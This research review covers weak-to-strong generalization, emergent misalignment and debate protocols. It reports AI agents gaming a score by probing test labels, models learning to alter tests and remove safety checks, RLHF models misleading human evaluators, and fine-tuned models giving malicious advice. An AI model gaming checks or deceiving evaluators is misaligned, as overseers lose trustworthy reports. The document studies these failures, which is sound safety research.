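In an appendix, Burns and colleagues varied the kind of error while keeping the error rate the same. They first trained linear classifiers on a model's internal activations for a set of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the activations, while the student could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the activations the supervisor couldn't use.

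| Source of the wrong labels | What the student learned |
|---|---|
| A supervisor that the student could imitate exactly | Many of the supervisor's errors, with little gain in accuracy |
| Random changes to correct labels | To answer much more accurately than the labels |
| An imitable supervisor, with random changes added to its labels | To answer about as accurately as the supervisor without the random changes |

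The mixture in the last row probably most resembles human labelling, which contains both systematic errors and slips. Training removed the slips and kept the systematic errors, as the cross-entropy argument predicts.

The researchers then fine-tuned whole models on labels with the same error rate as a small model's, but with the errors in different places. The errors fell at random, on the longest questions, on the shortest, on those the ceiling model was least sure of, or on those it was most confidently right about. The PGR varied widely between versions. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but with a small model's real errors they often improved and then got worse. They copied the errors on the longest questions much sooner, presumably because length is an easy rule to learn.

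The last experiment made imitation as easy as possible. The researchers added the supervisor's own answer to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so the student could copy it instead of working out how the supervisor would answer. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the method that reinforces confident answers, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046. The original questions, the labels and the student's knowledge were unchanged, so this is direct evidence that a model can learn either to imitate its supervisor or to surpass it, depending on how easy imitation is.

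### Are people easier to imitate than small models?

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to do so. This result may be peculiar to the set-up. GPT-4's pretraining gave it little practice at predicting which questions a much smaller model gets wrong, but a great deal at predicting what people write, including their mistakes. A future model may therefore be able to predict a human label almost as easily as the students in the last experiment could copy one. Burns and colleagues named this problem "imitation saliency" and warned that it could make their results too optimistic.

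They also worried that the students' pretraining text included people answering similar questions, which would make good answers easier to bring out. The AlexNet experiment is some evidence that such examples aren't essential, because its students had learned from images without labels. To test the analogy, the researchers suggested having primary-school children supervise the strongest available models.

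Later work also found that students gained more when their mistakes overlapped less with the supervisor's. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 tasks. Average accuracy was 75.1% for the students before training, 79.2% for the supervisors, 82.5% for the students after training and 86.3% for the ceiling models, giving a PGR of about 46%. The correlation between overlap and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy.

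Some of the gain came from knowledge that the supervisor had and the student lacked. When the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the trained student was right 42% of the time. The "ceiling" is therefore not an upper limit. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models and found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. If AI systems replace people as supervisors, their labels may contain the very errors that the student is least able to correct.

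### AI agents look for better methods

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents searched for ways to raise the PGR. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion, and the task was to choose the better of two chatbot responses. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with a different starting direction and a forum for sharing results, then reached 0.97 in five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

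The most successful method that the researchers describe in detail had a PGR of 0.93. It uses contrast-consistent search to find a pattern in the student's activations that may represent which response is better. The supervisor's labels are used to determine which end of the pattern means "better". Training then concentrates on examples where the pattern matches the supervisor's labels. A final stage trains the student to give confident answers that stay the same when the order of the two responses is reversed.

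Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, treats each label as evidence from an unreliable witness:

probability of an answer ∝ probability of the supervisor's label if that answer is true × student's initial probability for that answer

The method estimates the supervisor's reliability separately for different kinds of example. Where the supervisor seems unreliable, the method uses the student's initial prediction as the answer. The student trains on these estimated answers, and the method then updates them using the trained student's predictions.

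A third method, at 0.75, keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's internal representation. An example scores well if similar examples have the same label and a simple classifier can predict its label from the activations. This should remove random errors, but a mistake that people make predictably could also score well.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

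- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the supervisor.
- On programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, or grouped solutions by the model that had written them and worked out which groups were more often correct.
- Some trained many copies with different random settings, kept whichever scored best, and used it to train the next.
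- Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct labels for the test examples they were least sure about.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. The agents could still submit as many predictions as they liked, so the PGR of 0.97 partly reflects selection on the test set. Results on new tasks are better evidence. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, about twice the researchers' own result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at programming.

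The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which responses people found helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within random variation. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one with a PGR of 0.78. The method depends on the student having clear initial preferences, and the untrained production model had only weak ones between the responses. The researchers had asked it to answer "A" or "B" immediately, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have worked better.

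The agents could not see the correct labels, but every score they received came from comparing their predictions with those labels. A developer whose questions have no known answers could not run the same search. Methods found on questions with known answers might still work on other questions, though they carried over unevenly in the tests on mathematics, programming and Claude Sonnet 4. In Anthropic's later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the problems were also measurable. Agents reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour covered by public tests, and the best fixes also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

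### Why can a student beat its supervisor?

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions, a student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it fails to fit the supervisor's labels. They call this failure to fit the misfit:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

All three quantities are average squared differences. Suppose the supervisor's error is 25, of which 9 comes from a pattern of mistakes the student can represent and 16 from an unrelated pattern it cannot. A student that fits the labels as closely as it can will reproduce only the first pattern, so its misfit is 16 and its error is 9.

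The proof uses a version of Pythagoras' theorem, with the supervisor's labels, the truth and the student's answers as three points. The functions the student could learn must form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The truth is in this region, and the labels may be outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the labels. Seen from that point, the truth and the labels are at least 90 degrees apart. The squared distance between the labels and the truth is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances, and rearranging this gives the formula.

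If the student can represent all of the supervisor's mistakes, the labels are inside the region too. The nearest point is then the labels themselves, so the misfit is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. For a model that can predict human labels perfectly, that point is the imitating policy.

The conditions hold most naturally when a developer trains only the last layer of a network. Charikar and colleagues also allow for a student that can only approximate the truth and is trained on limited data, but the result then includes extra error terms. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to the cross-entropy loss used to train language models. Neither result covers fine-tuning a whole network, where the region is generally not convex.

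Limited training can also keep a student from learning its supervisor's errors. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) studied a student and a supervisor that were the same kind of linear model, so the student had no built-in advantage. The student outperforms the supervisor only if the number of weak labels is in an intermediate range. With too few labels it doesn't learn the task, and with too many it also learns the supervisor's errors.

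Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained large language models on the outputs of smaller ones and found that the students outperformed their supervisors only when the data was limited. With enough data, a student's loss rose again until it matched the supervisor's. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive error bounds which imply that fitting a weaker supervisor's labels too closely can make the student worse.

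### Learning which labels to trust

A developer can also try to remove the wrong labels before training. Burns and colleagues kept only the labels the supervisor was most confident about, which helped only when the labels were very inaccurate. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) warns that filtering can lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student weak on hard ones.

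In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network, the trust function, to estimate the probability that a supervisor's answer is right. Its input is the supervisor's final internal activations after answering the question. They train the network on a dataset with known answers, then apply it to other datasets. Only the labels with the highest estimated probabilities go into the student's training set.

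The table gives the accuracy of several students in percent. "Unfiltered" means the same number of weak labels without the trust function.

| Task and models | Supervisor | Student before training | Unfiltered | Trusted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| General knowledge, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
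| Competition mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

On general knowledge and mathematics, the students were far better than their supervisors before any training, so outperforming them afterwards doesn't show that the training helped. A comparison with training on correct labels is more informative. In the first three rows, training on the trusted labels worked nearly as well as training on correct ones, though in the first and third rows unfiltered labels were enough to produce most of the improvement.

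In the fourth row, training on the trusted labels gave higher accuracy than training on the correct ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that about 5% of the trusted moves disagreed with the answer key, and that many of these were still strong moves. But replacing those moves with the official answers lowered accuracy only from 44.1% to 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from which puzzles the trust function selected. The function tended to select easy puzzles, but an unfiltered set of equally easy puzzles gave only 35.9%. The selected examples also pushed the student in more consistent directions during training, which may explain part of the difference. When each student supervised the next, larger one, the final model reached 48.2%.

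The trust function needs some correct labels to learn from, and it becomes less reliable when the new questions have a different format, such as chess moves instead of multiple-choice answers. If the people who label its training examples always misjudge a hacked camera, it will learn to trust their wrong answer. The method is harder to apply to human supervisors, because a developer cannot read a person's internal activations. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

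### Is the most accurate supervisor the best one?

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that when several supervisors are available, the one that makes the fewest mistakes is not always the best choice. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student's error is lower when the supervisors' largest errors are of a kind that the student cannot represent, and so cannot learn. It can exceed 5 because the student has limitations of its own, which would cause errors even with perfect labels.

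A second example shows why a developer may be unable to tell whether training will help. Let u, z and v be three coin tosses, each worth +1 or −1. The supervisor's answer is always 2u + z + v. The student can use u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. We can compare two possible truths.

| True answer | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

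By ignoring v, the student loses correct information in the first case and avoids the supervisor's error in the second. The questions, the supervisor's answers and the student's answers are the same in both cases, so the misfit is 1 in both. Charikar's theorem does not apply because the truth depends on v, so the student cannot learn it. Without correct labels, the developer could not tell which case holds, however much data they had.

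A small number of correct labels can be enough to choose how to combine the supervisors. Li and Cai prove that with m supervisors and n correct labels, the expected loss from choosing the wrong combination is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n, however large the student is. Their results assume squared error and a student that learns linearly, and Li and Cai tested the results only on artificial data.

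Labels drawn at random may also miss rare kinds of question. If a hacked camera appears in one scene in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 scenes has about a 90% chance of including no hacked cameras.

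## What have language models learned from wrong, narrow or filtered answers?

In the weak-to-strong experiments, wrong labels made the student less accurate at the task it was learning. Training on wrong answers can also change how a language model behaves on unrelated questions, and training on some true answers has unwanted effects too.

### Bad code and bad advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. When the researchers asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice, which they called emergent misalignment.

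*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the original study. One model was trained on secure answers to the same requests. Another was trained on the insecure answers, but the requests were rewritten so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The second control suggests that the flaws themselves did not cause the misalignment. Insecure code is helpful to a teacher who asks for it, but giving it without warning to someone who wants working software is malicious or careless.

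Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, slightly more so when the errors were subtle, but fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

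The same thing happened when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer. They concluded that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Fine-tuning on wrong answers made some features more active, and one of these responded most strongly, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning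 on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits, because doing so lowers the loss.

This is close to the imitating policy, except that the model imitates an imagined bad adviser instead of the labeller. The fine-tuned models showed the behaviour on other subjects too, although they could have fitted the data just as well by learning a narrow exception, such as giving bad advice only about cars.

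### How many wrong answers does it take?

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but insecure code had only a mild effect even when it made up 75% of the answers. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when 5% of the answers were incorrect, although the models still scored zero on the misalignment test at that level.

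Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, trained GPT-4o on datasets in which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers were correct. In finance, health and law, the quality of the model's answers rose steeply between 10% and 25% correct and then levelled off. Broad misalignment was noticeable in these subjects only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong, and wrong code did not cause it. The paper recommends at least 50% correct data. Its results section calls the effect of 10% to 25% wrong answers insignificant, but its conclusion says that even 10% causes a dramatic drop in performance and safety. This contradiction makes the paper poor evidence that any particular share of wrong answers is tolerable.

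A more basic difficulty is that such thresholds depend on the questions used to test the model. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked each model the same questions with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The instruction made the questions look more like the coding data.

| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
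|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

When questions used the Python format, some misalignment remained even with 5% insecure code in the dataset. A developer who asked only the plain questions might conclude that a dataset can safely contain 90%.

The cue can also be an everyday topic, such as fish. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. This model had learned something closer to an exception, though it applied to much more than recipes.

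### How general is the effect?

Later work has reproduced emergent misalignment many times, but not in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 openly available models, and collected over a million responses. Since any fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training, they counted a model as affected if it behaved significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) showed it in both training runs.

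They also note that the original study's best-known result, about 20% misaligned answers, came from eight questions the researchers picked afterwards for their interesting answers. On the 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Model size is probably not the whole explanation. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues on Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model. It gave about 42% misaligned answers after training on bad medical data but none after training on insecure code. Code may be a weak trigger for misalignment, as Wang and colleagues' mixtures also suggest.

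Low rates of misalignment are hard to interpret. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports a test in which the training data expressed harmless but unusual preferences. After training on odd aesthetic tastes, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) met a common definition of misalignment. After training on a taste for toilet humour and similar things, 47 of 1,039 did (4.5%). An earlier study had found a rate of 4.0% after training on deliberately malicious code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the rate depends on which model judges the answers and on the cutoff for counting an answer as misaligned, and that a model that has only become less capable can look misaligned.

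Anyone training honest question-answerers most needs to know whether ordinary human mistakes have the same effect. Almost all the bad answers in these experiments came from language models told to be wrong. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong human-written solutions to mathematics problems and on vulnerable code from real projects. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but they also gave incoherent ones, and models trained on good human data did much the same. After the researchers excluded models that were too incoherent, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. The toxic persona feature was not very active either.

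This is somewhat reassuring. A student's algebra mistake does not suggest malice, so a model has less reason to infer a bad character from it. The researchers do not rule out broad misalignment from human data that is more clearly malicious, or in models with less previous training. A model that avoids broad misalignment can still learn to make the mistakes in its training data.

### Worse than before training

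A pretrained model already has its abilities, but Canavan and colleagues warn that fine-tuning it on erroneous human supervision can leave it worse than it was. They cite an experiment in *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025).

The experiment used 50,000 questions and answers, mostly about mathematics, from educational and quiz websites. Nobody had checked the answers. The paper reports in one place that over half were wrong, but in another that GPT-4o judged about 56% correct. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the same models on answers that GPT-4o had approved, on answers GPT-4o had written itself, or on critiques. The table gives average percentage accuracy on six mathematics tests.

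| Model | Before fine-tuning | Unchecked answers | Approved answers | GPT-4o's answers | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 20.2 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

Training on unchecked answers made all three models worse and nearly halved the score of Qwen2.5-7B. The theory of random errors is of little help here, because each question had only one answer, so a wrong answer had no correct ones to outnumber it.

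Wrong answers may not explain the whole decline. On one set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 85.4% to 59.5% after training on unchecked answers, but it also fell to 70.8% after training on approved ones. The model may have adopted the style of the solutions and lost a better way of working. The experiment is also an imperfect example of human supervision, because language models had extracted the answers from the websites and rewritten them.

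To train on critiques, the researchers showed the model a question and an unchecked answer, and taught it to write GPT-4o's assessment of that answer, so wrong answers served as examples of mistakes to recognise. This gave the best results for all three models. But the critic has to recognise the mistakes. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the critic, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 52.0% instead of 57.1%. A developer with a more capable model to act as critic does not face the problem of questions that nobody can answer reliably.

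Another way to use imperfect answers is to correct them. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) simulates unreliable supervisors with small language models and with people working under time limits. It argues that, under these conditions, improving the labels helps more than adding a stage of preference tuning.

### True answers that the model did not know

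People may label a question correctly using information the model doesn't have. Suppose the question is where a little-known painter was born, and the answer wasn't in the model's earlier training data. The intended response would be "I don't know", but training penalises that response because it doesn't match the label.

Suppose 100 towns are equally likely answers, given what the model has learned. One policy outputs "I don't know" 90% of the time and otherwise picks a town at random, which gives the labelled town a probability of 0.1% and a loss of 9.97 bits. A second policy always names a town at random, which gives the labelled town a probability of 1% and a loss of 6.64 bits. Training on the true label therefore favours confident guessing by 3.32 bits. After thousands of such examples, a model might learn to guess in other cases where it has no information.

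In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on questions it had to answer from memory, and varied how many of the examples contained facts that were new to it. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those that fitted what it already knew. As it learned them, the number of false answers it made up rose linearly. Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for a view close to the superficial alignment hypothesis.

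*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two studies of how this happens. In 2024, Kang and colleagues found that when a model is asked a question it can't answer, its response resembles the ones it learned for unfamiliar questions in fine-tuning. If those responses were confident names and dates, it gives a confident name or date. Sun and colleagues reported in 2025 that after a model learns a new fact, it is more likely to produce the words of that answer even in irrelevant contexts. The review points out that earlier experiments mostly mixed several kinds of knowledge in training, so it is hard to tell which kinds cause hallucinations.

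Kang's result suggests labelling unfamiliar questions "I don't know". The developer would first have to find out what each model knows, then change the labels as models learn more. Stopping training early may also help, because the model learns the new facts last. The answers were already accurate, so neither remedy involves correcting them.

### Training on approval

The experiments so far in this section mostly trained models on written answers, from which a model can pick up the mistakes people make. Preference tuning instead trains a model on people's approval of its own answers, so it can learn to make mistakes that people fail to notice, including ones no person would have made.

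In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models on question-answering and programming. When the reward reflected what evaluators would approve of, the models became more convincing to people without becoming more correct. They learned to exploit the evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them of wrong answers.

The researchers also tried a perfect reward, which a model received only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell. When models answered questions, this reward did not encourage good explanations, so these were generally unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure.

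Automatic graders can also miss cheating. Wang and colleagues trained a model from the o3-mini family on real programming tasks with a grader that didn't detect when the model altered the tests. By the end of training, the model was cheating about 80% of the time, while a copy trained with a stricter grader almost never cheated. The cheating model scored zero on their main test of misalignment. But it was more likely than the strictly graded copy to state answers confidently when finding them would have required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its goal.

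In both experiments a correct reward prevented most of the harm, so the problem was the accuracy of the grading. Grading errors are harder to prevent than errors in a fixed dataset, because the model keeps producing new answers and the grader has to grade every one correctly.

### Correct code, suspect reasoning

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, removed every bad answer from a dataset and still got bad behaviour. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with some tests for the solution, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so the model could pass it only by cheating and adding a special rule for that one input.

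The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28% of the time. They sampled ten solutions to each problem, used another language model to spot the cheating, and kept honest solutions. They then checked samples by hand and removed two or three cheating solutions that the second model had missed. This left 146 honest solutions, each with the reasoning that led to it.

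They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o-mini on these solutions together with the original instruction to cheat, and it cheated less than before, as one would expect. They fine-tuned another copy on the same data with only that instruction removed from the prompts. This copy cheated significantly more than the original model on new problems of the same kind.

The reasoning in the examples probably explains this. In half of them the model mentioned the tests, in 32% it said it intended to pass them, and in 20% it noticed that one was wrong. In one example, it considered adding special rules for the faulty tests, then decided to write the correct program first. Because the instruction had been deleted, the model learned to think this way without being asked. Thinking about cheating more often seems to have made it cheat more, even though every example ended with an honest solution.

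Whether the labels were perfect depends on what counts as the label. The final programs were correct, but in supervised fine-tuning the loss covers every word the model learns to produce, including, here, the reasoning. Several commenters on the post wanted to see the model trained on the programs alone, and the researchers agreed that this would be valuable. One commenter predicted that the increase would then mostly disappear.

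Another possibility is that the data carried hidden traces of the instruction that only a closely related model could pick up. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 solutions. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a great deal. In every model, training without the instruction led to more cheating than training with it, so hidden traces do not fully explain the result. The researchers confirmed the result only on these problems and a multiple-choice version of them, and they do not think this mechanism is why leading models cheat.

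Correct training text can also fail to teach the right skill. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) describes a pilot that trained Qwen3 models on corrections to their own mathematical mistakes. Every correction had passed an automatic check. The loss on new corrections went down, but the models did not become reliably better at recovering from errors. After training on the largest number of corrections, the smaller model's average accuracy on five tests was 7.25 points lower than before training, and the larger model's was 2.42 points lower. These figures are rough because the pilot used little more than 100 questions for each model.

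### What the fixes leave behind

Checking the answers would have prevented the harm from insecure code and much of the harm from unchecked mathematics, but not the harm from unfamiliar facts or honest programs, because those answers contained no mistakes. Accurate answers are therefore not enough to produce the intended behaviour, even when the test questions are the same kind as the training questions. Researchers have looked for fixes that change the training procedure or the prompts rather than the answers.

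Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early. In their experiments, models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill after 8 of 40 training steps, with no significant sign of misalignment. Across all the affected runs, models had also learned an average of 93% of the skill by the last safe point. With medical data, stopping early avoided misalignment in only 67% of cases. An early version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one when the researchers used prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour.

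Further training on good answers works quickly, at least on the surface. Wang and colleagues started with a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. After further training on about 120 secure answers, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. But Dubiński and colleagues found that some misalignment survived even 10,000 examples of good conversation. With the Python format, 0.41% of GPT-4o's answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. That is much better than the original model, but a fault this rare is also easier to miss.

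A third approach, inoculation prompting, leaves the bad answers in the data but adds an instruction that asks for them. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every insecure answer during training and removed it afterwards. The idea is that the instruction already accounts for the answers, so training doesn't need to change the model's character. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, this lowered GPT-4.1-mini's rate of misaligned answers from about 20% to 3%. In a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to examples that were both playful and brief. Asking for brevity during training produced a model that was almost as playful as usual but hardly any briefer.

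The unwanted behaviour does not go away completely. Tan and colleagues could bring it back with the instruction "You are evil", and to some degree with instructions that only mentioned writing code. In Dubiński's tests, telling GPT-4.1 to be "maximally truth-seeking" was enough. The method worked better when a model trained on answers it had written itself. After training on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the exact training instruction, and gave none under similar but harmless instructions. When another model had written the wrong answers, the rate under the exact training instruction was 21.6%. Training on its own answers barely helped Qwen3-32B.

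Azarbal has also proposed reversing the procedure that produced the model that cheated at programming. The model answers under an instruction that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on those answers with prompts that discourage it less. If the earlier explanation is right, the careful reasoning should carry over just as the suspect reasoning did.

Auditing the training data may not reveal the problem either. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean examples can strengthen the effect of bad ones that seem harmless by themselves. Monitoring a model's internal features might give a better warning, as the toxic persona feature did when only 5% of the answers were bad. Wang and colleagues caution that their case was easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had questions that reliably produced it.

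## Which assumptions about the data does an argument for safety rest on?

A developer can measure a model's loss on human labels, but not how the model will behave on questions that nobody has labelled. Predicting that behaviour from the loss requires several assumptions about the data.

### From low loss to intended behaviour

Consider the model's answer to a question, the label a person would give it, and the truth. If the model's answer is false, then either it differs from the label or the label is false too. So, for the questions that come up in use,

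share of false answers ≤ share where the model differs from the label + share where the label is false

Training reduces the first share on the right, but only directly for the training questions. It does nothing about the second. To conclude that the model will behave as intended in use, a developer needs premises like these:

1. The labels are correct, except for at most a known share.
2. The errors are not concentrated in the questions for which people will use the model.
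3. Labellers can observe everything that matters to the answer.
4. The training questions are representative of use, or the developer collects fresh labels as use changes.
5. The model cannot influence its own labels.
6. Where several policies fit the labels equally well, inductive bias favours the intended one.

| Premise | What can go wrong without it | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate labels | The model learns people's systematic errors | Have experts with more time relabel a random sample |
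| Errors not concentrated | A low average error rate hides a high one where it matters | Relabel questions from actual use, especially any that a search has selected |
| Labellers see what matters | The model learns to make things look good | Give some labellers the full records and compare their labels with the rest |
| Representative questions or fresh labels | Low loss in training says little about use | Keep measuring the loss on recent questions |
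| No influence on labels | The model scores well by changing what people see or believe | Compare the labels of people who have had no contact with the model |
| Ties settled in favour of the intended policy | The model imitates people on questions they get wrong | Withhold known answers from training and check the model against them |

The last premise is needed only for questions that people would label incorrectly, because the intended and imitating policies agree on the others. A developer who doubts that inductive bias will help can instead try to expand the range of questions that people judge correctly, and keep the model within that range. This is the purpose of AI debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person decides who won. Proponents hope that people can judge arguments they could not have thought of, as long as an equally capable opponent points out the flaws.

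### Wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions

In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, proposed assuming that the people judging a debate are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a distribution μ. Their errors can be systematic or random, and nobody needs to know which questions they get wrong.

The assumption means little until someone chooses μ, the distribution of questions. It could be the natural distribution of questions that people normally receive, or the distribution of questions that reach the judge once training has taught the debaters to play well. These can be very different, because a debater defending a false claim benefits from steering the debate towards a question the judge will get wrong.

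Suppose people are wrong on 1% of natural questions. A debater draws n natural questions at random, recognises any that the judge would get wrong, and asks the judge one of those. The judge then errs with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Questions to choose from | Judge's error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

The judge is as capable in the last row as in the first. More generally, if training makes each question at most R times as common as it is under μ, the error rate is at most Rε. When ε is 1%, this bound reaches 100% at R = 100 and no longer limits the error rate. The same problem arises without a debate when the SmartVault's planner searches for plans that people approve of.

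The developer can record which questions the trained debaters ask, whereas the natural distribution may be hard to determine. Whichever distribution the developer chooses, they are still assuming that people are right on all but a fraction ε of the questions in it.

### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

The institute's researchers also proposed a debate protocol to cope with these errors. One debater, Alice, tries to convince the judge that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ. If the debate puts a marked question to a person, Bob may replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.

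Suppose Alice's claim is false, and her argument works only because people mistake glass copies for diamonds. If questions about glass copies are rare enough under μ, Bob can mark them all and supply the correct answers. If Alice's claim is true, Bob can insert false answers in the same way, so she needs an argument that does not depend on any small set of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when such an argument exists.

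Bob cannot write his rule down, because it has to cover every possible question. The researchers suggested using a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, made at the start of the debate. Under the protocol, Cliff decides whether to mark a question and is then reset, so that earlier questions cannot affect later answers. The developer also draws questions from μ and counts how many Cliff marks, which can be done without having the correct answers. However, Cliff must have worked out a good rule in advance, and the researchers did not know how to build the rule up gradually during the debate. They also did not know how much of the guarantee would still hold if the debaters had limited computing power.

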